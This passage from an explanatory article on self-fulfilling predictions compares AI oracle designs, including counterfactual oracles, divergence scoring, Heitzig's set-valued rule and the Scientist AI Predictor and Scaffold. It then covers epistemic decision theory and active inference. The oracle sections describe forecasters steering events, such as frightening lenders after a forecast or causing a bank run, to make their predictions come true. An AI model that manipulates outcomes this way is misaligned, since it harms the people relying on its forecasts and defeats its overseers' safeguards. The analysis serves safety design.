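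In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that anyone reading such an answer knows its premise is false. If the outcome depends on the reader's beliefs, he writes, the answer "describes the wrong world". This is a serious problem for a lender who wants to know how likely default is now, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent the harm. A town deciding whether to build a flood barrier needs to know the risk if it does nothing, which is roughly what a counterfactual oracle predicts.

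*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version without a reward function, in which the oracle learns to predict its next observation and a special message marks each time its prediction is erased. The operators can ask for one prediction with the message and one without it. If the answers are 0.3 and 0.6, the gap suggests how much the forecast could affect the outcome. But the prediction without the message is self-confirming, which the design was meant to avoid.

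Hiding answers also limits what the operators can ask. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it must still give the treatment when the answer is hidden, or the automatic process will have no outcome to score the answer against. And if the operators hide one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only one question in 100. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model that the system uses for planning. The operators then never have to hide a real answer, but the forecast depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody sees the answer.

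### When oracles read or affect one another

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

The same thing can happen by accident if two agencies each run a counterfactual oracle and hide their forecasts at different times. Suppose the company's lenders respond to whichever forecast they see. When agency A hides its forecast, the lenders still read agency B's, so A's oracle learns to predict 0.3 plus half of B's forecast, and B's oracle likewise learns to predict 0.3 plus half of A's. If the agencies rarely hide their forecasts at the same time, both oracles settle close to 0.6, the self-fulfilling figure, although neither gains anything from its own influence. The agencies could prevent this by always hiding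 their forecasts together, but they would need the cooperation of every other forecaster the lenders read.

A capable oracle might also reason its way to self-fulfilling answers that training never rewarded. Suppose it can tell which answers people will read. It might have learned to answer always as though nobody would read the answer, or to work out which answer would come true if people read it and give that one when it has readers. Both policies would do equally well on the hidden answers used for training, much as several objectives fit the historical data that Rubi and Johannes discuss. The operators can reduce this risk by deciding whether to hide an answer only after the oracle has given it. An oracle that assumed it had readers would then make errors on hidden answers, and training would correct them. This protection fails if the oracle can predict the decision.

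Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a short list of answers that the operators consider safe. It might name one of several shares, but it could not write a persuasive message. The list limits what an answer can do, but the oracle still has an incentive to influence events. People read every answer before the outcome is known, so the oracle could gain by naming a share that rises because it was named. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when an answer is announced.

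### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting the unpredictability of the outcome from the expected Brier loss, which leaves only the squared error,

(p − f(p))².

They call this quantity the performative divergence. In the company example, it is 0 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1, so the agency no longer gains by announcing certain default. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a correct forecast exists and the original scoring rule is strictly proper, every forecast with the lowest divergence is correct. For conditional forecasts, the result covers only actions that people might take after hearing the forecast.

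The scorer does not know how unpredictable the event was and must estimate it from outcomes. A single default doesn't show whether default was certain or merely unlucky, so the scorer needs at least two similar cases with the same forecast. If the event occurs in a proportion m of n cases, the estimated divergence for a forecast p is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for random differences between m and the true probability. It is undefined when n = 1 because it would require dividing by zero. The table shows the estimates when the agency gives the same forecast to two similar companies.

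| Companies that default | Estimate for a forecast of 0.6 | Estimate for a forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.16 | 0 |
| One | −0.24 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.36 | 1 |
| Average, given the true probabilities | 0 | 0.04 |

An individual estimate can be far too high or even negative, but the estimates' averages equal the true squared errors. An agency that cares about its average score therefore does best by announcing 0.6.

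The averages are right only if the companies default independently. If a recession would ruin both or neither, m is always 0 or 1 and the subtracted term is always zero. The score is then just the Brier loss, and the agency again does best by announcing that default is certain. So this method could suit loans or hospital patients, whose outcomes are numerous and often nearly independent, but not a general election.

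Divergence scoring gives all fixed points the same score. If forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for a bank run would each be correct once published, both have a divergence of zero. The AI system in the newspaper example would no longer have a reason to announce that a run was certain, but it would have no reason to avoid a run either. Its choice might depend on something as arbitrary as where its training began.

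Boeken and colleagues define a proper score for a forecaster that knows how people will react. A forecaster that is unsure how they will react may still have a reason to steer events. Suppose it knows that announcing 0.9 would make the bank's true chance of failure exactly 0.9, but thinks that announcing 0.1 would make the chance either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability. Its expected divergence from the true chance is 0 if it announces 0.9 and 0.01 if it announces 0.1, so it does better by announcing 0.9 and causing the run. The score removes the incentive to make events more predictable, but the forecaster still gains by bringing about situations it understands well.

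Divergence scoring also leaves an incentive to act after the forecast. If the agency has announced 0.6 and then discovers that the true chance is 0.5, it can improve its score by quietly frightening a few lenders to raise the chance toward 0.6. A counterfactual oracle cannot do this if the operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that forecasts affect events, since people consult a forecaster because they want its answer to influence them. He worries that when several answers would each come true if given, a capable system could choose the one that leads to the outcome it prefers. His oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines which probabilities are in the set.

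In its simplest form, the rule builds a set of probabilities, starting with the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. The oracle works out how likely the event would be if people acted on that figure, and adds the result to the set. It then does the same for every selection of figures from the set, and also adds any figure that the results approach but never reach. It continues until nothing new appears.

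Heitzig calls the finished set the *least fixed point*. It is a fixed point because acting on any part of it leads to a probability already in the set. It is the least one because every other set with this property contains it. He proves that a least fixed point always exists, even when no single forecast would be correct.

For the company, the rule starts at 0.3. If lenders act on 0.3, the chance of default is 0.45. Acting on 0.45 gives 0.525, acting on 0.525 gives 0.5625, and the figures approach 0.6. If the oracle must report an unbroken range, Heitzig's theorem gives the range from 0.3 to 0.6, provided that

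- the true probability changes continuously with a single published forecast and never falls as the forecast rises;
- a published range never leads to a probability outside those that its individual figures would produce.

The formula f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p meets the condition on single forecasts but does not specify how lenders react to a range. Suppose they act on its midpoint. A range from 0.3 to 0.6 then has the same effect as a forecast of 0.45, so the chance of default is 0.525. This lies between 0.45 and 0.6, the chances of default if lenders acted on the ends of the range instead. The same holds for every other range, so the theorem applies.

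The result also depends on requiring the oracle to report an unbroken range. If it could report any set, and lenders acted on the highest figure, the set would contain only 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, plus 0.6.

The lower half of the range from 0.3 to 0.6 is of little use to a lender. If lenders act on any figure in the range, the chance of default is at least 0.45, so it can be lower only if they ignore the answer. Heitzig's rule always includes that possibility. Without it, the only range that would reproduce itself is the single figure 0.6.

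In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced, and the chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. He also assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance towards 0.4, which breaks the condition on ranges. If the answer doesn't have to be an unbroken range, the rule gives roughly 0.10 to 0.26 plus scattered points up to 0.40, so the founder would not learn that 0.8 and 0.9 were also correct.

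Heitzig offers a variant whose range includes every correct single forecast. For the start-up, that range is 0.10 to 0.90, which tells the founder very little. He considers the choice between the two versions an open question. The oracle has no discretion under either version, but the designers choose which one to use, and their choice could affect whether the founder gives up.

Self-defeating forecasts can produce even wider ranges. In the Covid-19 example, an outbreak is certain if nobody publishes a forecast, but publishing a probability of 1 prevents it. The rule therefore includes both 0 and 1 and, because the range is unbroken, every probability between them. No outcome could prove this answer wrong, but it would not help the authorities decide what to do.

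To apply the rule, the oracle must estimate what would happen after answers it never gives. Developers observe an outcome only for the answer that people read, and Heitzig lists estimating the other outcomes as an unsolved problem. He suggests using one program to estimate the effects of possible answers and another to search for the set, so that developers can train the first for accuracy alone.

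### The Scientist AI programme

Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in 2025 and suggested having it predict events in a simulated world where it does not exist or has no effect. Like a counterfactual oracle, it would give the company a 0.3 chance of default. Another copy of the system would also check each prediction and withhold any that would influence the world unethically, for example by affecting an election.

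Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit developing the system, revised this approach in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They write that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, but one that allows for it may have an incentive to make its predictions come true. They suggest that every question in training take the form "What would the probability of this event be if the system answered q?", for different values of q. The answers would resemble conditional forecasts, except that the condition is the system's own forecast. The researchers say that nobody yet knows how to ensure that these answers are accurate.

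*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea by splitting the work between two programs. The *Predictor* estimates how likely an event would be after each answer that could be published. The *Scaffold*, ordinary code that people can inspect, selects what to publish. For the company, the Predictor would estimate a probability of 0.3 + 0.5q for each published forecast q, and the Scaffold would look for the value of q that equals this estimate, which is 0.6.

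If several forecasts match, the Scaffold chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit, such as which would cause less harm. If none matches, it can publish one that comes close. Heitzig proposes his rule as an alternative criterion that requires no judgement, though he notes that it produces a set of answers, while the Scaffold publishes only one.

The Scaffold can also withhold an answer if publishing it would multiply the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. In the company example, a forecast of 0.6 raises the odds of default from 3 to 7 to 6 to 4, a factor of 3.5. If the designers counted default as a harm and set the limit at a factor of two, the Scaffold would publish nothing. But lenders who knew about this limit might take the silence as a bad sign.

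The Predictor should have no incentive to steer events because its developers train it only on a fixed set of past data. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of its answers. Developers may add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, as long as they do not reward the Predictor for having caused them. But they may not choose between versions of the Predictor by how accurate they proved after release, which rules out the type of selection that led Krueger's models to influence their data. This rule may be hard to keep, since customers will prefer the product with the best record.

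Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one likely to cause a specified harm despite the Scaffold's checks. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training data equally well, and the factor by which training could increase that share. The guarantee is strong only if both numbers are small, which they argue but do not prove. They reason that a major harm would require many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training rewards such coordination.

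The guarantee covers only a single Predictor, not several interacting, so the problem of the two agencies remains open. It also does not cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that converts ordinary text into training data, but do not give a finished algorithm for it. Their case for the system is still theoretical.

### Comparing the designs

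The table applies each design to the company and assumes that lenders act on the midpoint of a range.

| Design | Published answer | True chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier loss | 1 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Divergence scoring | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Heitzig's rule | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Scientist AI (2026), if the Scaffold publishes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Scientist AI (2026), if the Scaffold withholds | None | 0.3 |

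All four designs can give honest answers, but to different questions. The counterfactual oracle correctly gives the risk without its forecast, 0.3, which misleads only a lender who takes it as the current risk. A lender setting an interest rate needs the risk after publication, 0.6. A regulator deciding whether to publish anything needs both figures to see how much publication would raise the risk. The Scientist AI Predictor could provide both if its estimates were accurate, while divergence scoring produces only the 0.6.

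The most accurate forecast, 0.6, is worse for the company than the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 0.3. The chance of default is 0.3 if nothing is published, and it rises to 0.6 if the forecast is 0.6 but only to 0.45 if the forecast is 0.3. If the same numbers described a start-up's chance of success, the forecast of 0.6 would be both more accurate and more helpful.

The designs differ most when several forecasts are correct. Suppose depositors are so nervous that a bank will fail with probability 0.9 if nobody publishes a forecast, but publishing a forecast of 0.1 would calm them enough to make that forecast correct. The counterfactual oracle and Heitzig's rule both give 0.9. Divergence scoring rates 0.1 and 0.9 equally. The Scaffold publishes 0.1 if its designers have told it to prefer the less harmful of two correct forecasts and have counted bank failures as a harm.

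## Is it rational to believe something because the belief makes itself true?

A belief can affect its own truth even if nobody else hears of it. In *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, the philosopher William James imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can succeed. If he is confident, his nerves will hold and he will probably land safely. If he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, then jump badly and fall. James concludes that the climber should believe what he wants to be true, because either belief will prove right and only confidence will save him.

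James was arguing against the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is wrong to believe anything without sufficient evidence. The University of Notre Dame's *Is it ever ok to believe something without sufficient evidence?* retells Clifford's example of a shipowner who believes without good evidence that his ship is seaworthy. The ship sinks with everyone aboard, and Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths. James's argument about the climber relies on confidence steadying the climber's legs. It does not help the shipowner, because his confidence has no effect on the ship's condition, so the response function f is flat in his case.

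### Practical reasons and evidence

A practical reason for a belief is a benefit of holding it, whether or not it is true. If someone offered you £1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a practical reason to believe it but no evidence for it. Practical reasons can also conflict with evidence. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a person whose evidence suggests that their partner is cheating, but who would be better off believing otherwise.

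The climber's case is harder to classify because his belief that he will succeed benefits him by making itself true. Before he becomes confident, he has a practical reason for the belief but no evidence for it. Once he is confident and knows that confidence helps climbers succeed, his confidence is evidence that he will succeed.

### Beliefs as options

Epistemic decision theory can be used to analyse such cases. It describes a person's beliefs by their credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. It treats the possible credences as options the person could choose among, and evaluates them by their accuracy. Many of its supporters hold that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs, and that we should follow the rules of rational belief because doing so is a good way to be accurate.

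One such rule is probabilism, which requires credences to obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Credences that break the laws of probability, as this person's do, are called *incoherent*.

In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce defended probabilism by appealing to accuracy. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it will not. Whether or not it rains, one credence has a Brier loss of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a total loss of 0.50, so this coherent pair is more accurate in either case. Joyce argued that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens.

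This comparison assumes that the person's credences have no effect on the weather. Early work in epistemic decision theory made the same assumption, as McCarthy did for scoring rules. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined what happens without it.

### Leap, Promotion and Imps

Greaves's case *Leap* is a precise version of James's story. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. So f(p) = p, every credence is a fixed point, and the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p). This loss is 0.25 if his credence is 0.5, and zero if it is 0 or 1. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he would want to be certain, but he would not care whether he was certain of success or of failure.

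In *Promotion*, Alice's boss is insecure and prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice cannot hide what she thinks, so if her credence that she will get the promotion is p, her chance of getting it is 1 − p. Her expected loss is

(2p − 1)² + p(1 − p) = 3p² − 3p + 1,

which is lowest at p = 1/2. That is also the only fixed point. If her credence were 0.3, her chance would be 0.7, but if she corrected her credence to 0.7, her chance would fall to 0.3, and further corrections would take her back and forth forever. Accuracy and ambition conflict here, because Alice is sure to get the promotion only if she is certain that she won't.

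The *Imps* case has caused the most trouble. Emily is walking in a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Emily also needs a credence that each of the ten will come out, which in the table is assumed to equal that probability.

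| Credence in the child she sees | Chance that each other child comes out | Loss on the child she sees | Expected loss on the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily's total inaccuracy is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0, when she is certain that there is no child in front of her. She is then as wrong as she can be about that child in exchange for being exactly right in her other ten beliefs, an offer that Greaves calls an "epistemic bribe".

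### What does the Imps case show?

Most people think Emily would be irrational to accept the bribe. If they are right, rational belief cannot simply be whatever produces the most accuracy. Emily is most accurate overall if she denies what she sees when there are five or more children in the summerhouse, and if she believes it when there are three or fewer. With exactly four, her total inaccuracy is 1 whatever she believes. It would be odd if she had to count the children before deciding whether to trust her eyes. Another measure of accuracy would move the break-even point, but Konek and Levinstein accept that a similar bribe exists for every reasonable measure.

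Greaves asked whether the theory needed only a better way to calculate expected accuracy. Decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate an act that is correlated with an outcome. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act, while causal decision theory uses the probability the outcome would have if the agent performed it. Both theories have counterparts that evaluate beliefs instead of acts.

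Suppose half of all climbers have good balance. These climbers have a credence of 0.9 that they will succeed, and nine in ten do. The others have a credence of 0.1, and one in ten succeeds. Confidence itself has no effect on success. On the evidential version, a climber who does not know which group he is in should favour a credence of 0.9 or 0.1, because his expected loss is only 0.09 given that he adopts either one. On the causal version, he should favour 0.5, because that is his chance of success whatever he believes.

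Greaves found that a variant of the causal version gives sensible answers in most of her puzzle cases, but none of the theories handles cases like Imps well. Emily's credence causes the children to come out, so the causal and evidential calculations give the same totals, and both favour taking the bribe.

### Should beliefs fit the world or change it?

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's problem comes from evaluating beliefs as if they were actions. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake and should change what is in the basket. If the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Beliefs are like the detective's notes because they are supposed to match the world.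 An action is good if it changes the world in ways the agent wants, but making itself true does not make a belief good.

We can therefore ask two questions about Emily's credences. Would *adopting* them lead to more accuracy than adopting others? And would some other credences be closer to the truth, given the world as it is? Konek and Levinstein hold that only the second question concerns epistemic rationality, the rationality of beliefs as beliefs. On their account, a person is irrational if they prefer some other credences to their own as a description of the world, or if their evidence means they should.

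Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her. She has conclusive evidence that the child is there, so the same credences with a 1 in place of that 0 would be more accurate. She should therefore prefer them to her own, even though adopting them would make the other children less likely to come out and leave her less accurate overall. If she instead believes what she sees and has credence 0.5 that each of the other children will come out, she has no such reason to prefer different credences.

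| Case | Credences that lead to the most accuracy | Credences Konek and Levinstein allow |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imps (the child Emily sees) | 0 | 1 |

The middle column lists the performatively optimal credences, for accuracy as a goal, and the right-hand column lists the performatively stable ones, for accuracy as a standard.

Konek and Levinstein also argue that the effect of a belief on accuracy is a practical matter. Building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary could make your beliefs more accurate too, and you might do both if you cared only about accuracy. But you wouldn't be epistemically irrational for leaving the diary alone. Konek and Levinstein see no reason to treat the act of adopting a belief differently. If Emily cared only about accuracy and could make herself accept the bribe, doing so would be practically rational,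 but the resulting belief would be irrational.

This account needs an extra principle. If Emily has convinced herself that there is no child, she will calculate that her credences are perfectly accurate and see nothing to regret. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy using the objective chances that her evidence gives her, even where her credences differ from them. They concede that this principle is not fully general, because someone could invent a case that rewards inaccurate credences about the chances themselves.

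The philosopher Jennifer Carr raised a different difficulty. Supporters of epistemic decision theory wanted to justify rules such as probabilism by showing that they are good means to accuracy. But under Konek and Levinstein's theory, Emily should hold credences that she knows will be less accurate than others she could have had. Carr argued that the usual accuracy arguments rely on decision rules that differ from those of ordinary decision theory, and that these rules need a justification beyond the value of accuracy.

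Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy about birthday presents. You could give your partner a present they want by buying socks and slipping them a pill that makes them want socks, or by paying attention and buying what they already want. The pill is more reliable, but only the second method fits the present to the person. Rules of rational belief, they say, are likewise a means only to the accuracy that comes from fitting beliefs to the world. This explains why the rules forbid the bribe, but it gives up the idea that more accuracy is always better. Carr's challenge is then to explain why it should matter how a belief became accurate, and Konek and Levinstein's answer rests on Anscombe's distinction.

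### Trading one truth for others

Bob's belief in *Leap* makes itself true, whereas Emily's false belief makes her other beliefs true. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, thinks that cases like Emily's reveal a general mistake in explaining what we ought to believe by the value of having true beliefs. In ethics, a theory that adds up benefits across people may justify sacrificing one person to help several others, and critics say that such a theory ignores the separateness of persons. Berker argues that adding up accuracy across beliefs similarly ignores the separateness of propositions.

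His objection also works without mind-readers. Suppose an atheist scientist can get a research grant only from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is too poor a liar to pretend. If she came to believe in God, she could use the grant to learn many truths about other subjects. Even if God does not exist, she would gain many true beliefs in exchange for one false one. But the grant is no evidence that God exists, and few people would call her belief reasonable.

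*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes one defence of believing what fits our evidence, which is that doing so gives us the best chance of reaching the truth. That is a good general policy, but the scientist has good reason to think her case is an exception. The defence succeeds only if it concerns the truth of the particular belief, and then it no longer adds up accuracy across beliefs.

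Konek and Levinstein's theory adds up accuracy but also avoids the trade, because it compares credences while holding the world and the evidence fixed. The comparison leaves out the grant and the discoveries it would pay for, so a false belief in God makes the total worse. Berker's argument is therefore strong against accuracy as a goal, but much weaker against accuracy as a standard that each belief must meet.

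### Can accuracy favour incoherent beliefs?

Also in 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie argued that pursuing accuracy can require incoherent credences, which would undermine Joyce's defence of probabilism. In Caie's examples, what a person believes partly determines whether a proposition is true. Konek and Levinstein discuss a similar case, a version of *Promotion* in which the boss will certainly promote Alice if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and will certainly not promote her otherwise.

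Suppose that Alice has one credence that she will get the promotion and another that she won't, and that her boss reacts only to the first. Coherent credences must add up to 1, and the best coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. With that pair, she does not get the promotion, and her total Brier loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she instead keeps the 0.5 for getting it and raises her credence that she won't to 1, the second credence is exactly right and her total loss falls to 0.25, although her credences are now incoherent because they add up to 1.5.

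Joyce's argument doesn't rule this out, because it compares sets of credences in a world that stays the same. If the boss's decision were fixed, credences of 0 and 1 would be more accurate than 0.5 and 1. But if Alice lowered her first credence to 0, the boss would promote her and both beliefs would be completely wrong.

The problem can arise without a jump. Suppose the agency in the company example, with an influence of 0.5, must also report a probability of survival, which lenders ignore. It still does best to report 0 for default, but it reports the true 0.8 for survival, because a false survival figure would not influence anyone.

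Konek and Levinstein reject Alice's incoherent pair for the same reason that they reject the bribe. Alice knows that she won't get the promotion, so she should prefer a credence of 0 to her 0.5. But this reply leaves her with no rational credence. If her credence is below 1/2, she knows she will get the promotion and should prefer 1, and if it is 1/2 or higher, she knows she won't and should prefer 0. The forecaster in the social-distancing example had the same problem, because no forecast would have been correct.

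Konek and Levinstein accept this result and argue that practical choices can be just as hopeless. Betsy must press one of two buttons that detect her preferences. Whichever button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one button pays $10 and the other nothing. So if she prefers one button, she knows that the other would pay more, and if she is indifferent, she knows that one button is better. They attribute this to the world, not to the theory of rationality. Someone who thinks that rationality can never demand the impossible will not be satisfied, but that person needs to say which credence Alice should have. The accuracy-seeker's answer is unattractive because it gives her a credence of 0.5 in something she knows is false.

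### When several credences would each be correct

In *Leap*, Bob knows from his evidence how his chance depends on his credence, but not which credence to have. If his credence is 0.2, his chance is 0.2, so his credence fits the evidence. The same is true at 0.9. More evidence about this dependence would not help, because he already knows it exactly. Konek and Levinstein's standard permits every credence, and treating accuracy as a goal only narrows the choice to 0 and 1.

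Bob can choose what to believe for a practical reason without going against the evidence. If he wants to live, he should be certain that he will succeed, and he can be certain without deceiving himself because he knows that anyone in his position who is certain will succeed. Once he has formed the belief, he has conclusive evidence for it, though a critic could object that he formed it for its benefits and not in response to evidence. In this special case, James's advice is compatible with a strict concern for truth.

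Real climbers' confidence has a more limited effect. Suppose that a climber's chance of success is

f(p) = 0.5 + 0.3p,

so that it is 0.5 if he is certain of failure and 0.8 if he is certain of success. The three roles for accuracy then recommend three different credences.

| Role of accuracy | Credence | Chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.204 |
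| Goal | 0.875 | 0.763 | 0.194 |
| Means to survival | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only 0.714 is a fixed point, so here the evidence does settle what to believe. A climber who follows James and becomes certain of success raises his chance of surviving by nearly nine percentage points, but only to 0.8, so his belief is too high by 0.2. He can hold it only by ignoring or forgetting what he knows about f. The supervisor who wanted to calm depositors faced the same limit, since she could get a fully informed public to believe only a forecast that would prove correct.

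The mistaken belief does James's climber no harm because the leap is his only way out. Suppose instead that he could wait for a rescue party, which would give him a 0.9 chance of survival. If his credence that he would survive the leap is 0.714, he will wait. If he has convinced himself that he is certain to survive it, he will jump, and his chance of survival will be 0.8.

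## Can predicting one's own choices crowd out one's other goals?

The climber who ignores the rescue party passes up the better option because he believes something false. An agent can also pass up the better option without any false belief, if it cares about being right as well as about what it gets. Suppose an agent chooses whatever gives the highest value of

expected payoff − w × expected Brier loss,

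where w is the weight it gives to accuracy. If w is 0, the agent cares only about the payoff. As w grows, the agent will give up more of the payoff for a more accurate forecast.

### Two ways in which accuracy can cost money

Suppose this agent can choose between a sure payment of 1 and a fair coin toss that pays 3 or nothing. Its best forecast of winning the toss is 0.5, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25, but it can forecast the sure payment perfectly. If w is the weight it puts on Brier loss, the toss is worth 1.5 − 0.25w to the agent and the sure payment is worth 1. When w exceeds 2, the agent takes the sure payment, even though the toss pays 0.5 more on average.

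This is the incentive towards predictability again, and it differs from ordinary caution about risk, although the two can look alike. If w is 8, the toss is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 to the agent, so it would rather pay 0.4 than toss the coin for free. A cautious person who prefers more money to less would never pay to avoid a free gamble that cannot lose money. The agent would also swap the toss for a one-in-ten chance of the same prize, because a bet that usually fails is easier to forecast.

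Now suppose that an agent is choosing between a £5 note and a £10 note, and has already forecast with certainty that it will take the £5. Taking the £5 is worth 5. Taking the £10 is worth 10 − w, because the forecast would then have a Brier loss of 1, which the agent weights by w. If w exceeds 5, the agent takes the £5. It does so because of the forecast it has already made, not because the £5 is more predictable, since it could have forecast either choice perfectly.

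Even an uncertain forecast can lead the agent to take the £5. If it gave a probability of p to taking the £5, it does so whenever w(2p − 1) is greater than 5. When w is 10, this means any p above 0.75. But an agent with the same w that was certain it would take the £10 would do so, and its forecast would be just as accurate. The accuracy objective leads the agent to take the £5 only because something else, such as habit or an earlier mistake, led it to forecast that choice.

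The two effects need different remedies. If the agent can revise its forecast until it acts, and only the last version counts, it will forecast the £10 and take it. It would still have a reason to avoid the coin toss, which is unpredictable however late the agent makes its forecast. Under divergence scoring, which ignores the unpredictability of the outcome, the agent would accept the toss because a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, but it would still have a reason to keep to the £5.

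How much expected payoff the agent can give up depends on how many forecasts it makes. The Brier loss of a single forecast lies between 0 and 1, so an agent that makes one forecast never gives up more than w. An agent that forecasts 100 consequences of each choice and adds up the losses might give up as much as 100w.

### Intentions as predictions

The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks something like this attachment is central to human action. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he argues that people want to know what they are doing, and therefore tend to do what they expect to do. Someone who expects to walk straight home but goes into a pub would be puzzled by their own behaviour. On his view, an intention is a belief about what one will do. Because of this tendency, forming the belief helps make it true, so people can form it without prior evidence.

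Velleman can reply to the objection that this lets someone take the £5 because they expect to. He can say that people want to understand themselves, which requires more than predicting correctly. They want to do what makes sense given their desires and circumstances, and a person who wants money can make better sense of taking the £10. A person's other goals are therefore part of what they are trying to understand. But this doesn't completely remove the attachment, because people who think of themselves as cowards may find it easier to make sense of running away than of standing firm.

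The philosopher Michael Bratman objected to equating intention with belief. An absent-minded person can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home without believing they will remember to.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, also separates predicting from deciding. A tennis player might predict that she will lose a match or decide to throw it. Either way she expects to lose, but she bases the prediction on evidence about her opponent and the decision on reasons for losing. In another case, neuroscientists who can control a volunteer's thoughts tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but she will not walk intentionally unless she also decides to.

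The example shows that a person can predict an action without intending it, which Velleman accepts. He counts a belief as an intention only if it arises from a desire for it to come true, but the volunteer's belief comes from what the scientists told her. Bratman's example is harder for him because the absent-minded person has an intention but lacks the belief.

### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, represents preferences as predictions. On this theory, an animal that needs a body temperature of 37°C has a model that gives a high probability to observing 37°C. If the animal gets cold, it makes the prediction come true by shivering or moving into the sun.

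To choose between plans, such an agent minimises a quantity called expected free energy. One common form is

G = D(Q, P) + A.

Here Q gives the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan, and P gives the probabilities that represent its preferences. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P and is zero when they match. A is the *ambiguity*, the average uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the state of the world.

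The "dark room" problem is the objection that an animal trying to avoid surprises should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that what counts as surprising depends on what the animal expects. If its model predicts regular meals, going hungry in a dark room is very surprising. Another reply is that expected free energy favours plans from which the agent will learn something, so an agent in a dark room has a reason to switch on the light.

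The coin toss shows that both replies have some merit. We can convert payoffs into preferred probabilities by making the probability of each payoff x proportional to e^x. The payoffs 0, 1 and 3 then have preferred probabilities of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

| Option | Divergence | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment of 1 | 2.17 | 0 | 2.17 |
| Toss, as pure chance | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
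| Toss that reveals a hidden fact | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

The agent prefers the lowest figure, so it accepts the toss. If the toss is pure chance, the toss's advantage is 0.5, which equals the difference in average payoff. The agent therefore has no bias towards predictable options. If the toss also reveals something, such as which of two prizes someone had already put in a box, the agent prefers it even more strongly.

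Under this defence, P is no longer a forecast in the ordinary sense. An animal freezing on a mountain should not expect its temperature to stay at 37°C, but the theory requires P to keep predicting that it will. If P were updated to fit the evidence instead, an animal that had always been hungry would come to expect hunger, and a meal would surprise it. The theory avoids the dark-room problem by protecting some predictions from evidence, and those predictions function as goals.

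### Does deliberation exclude self-prediction?

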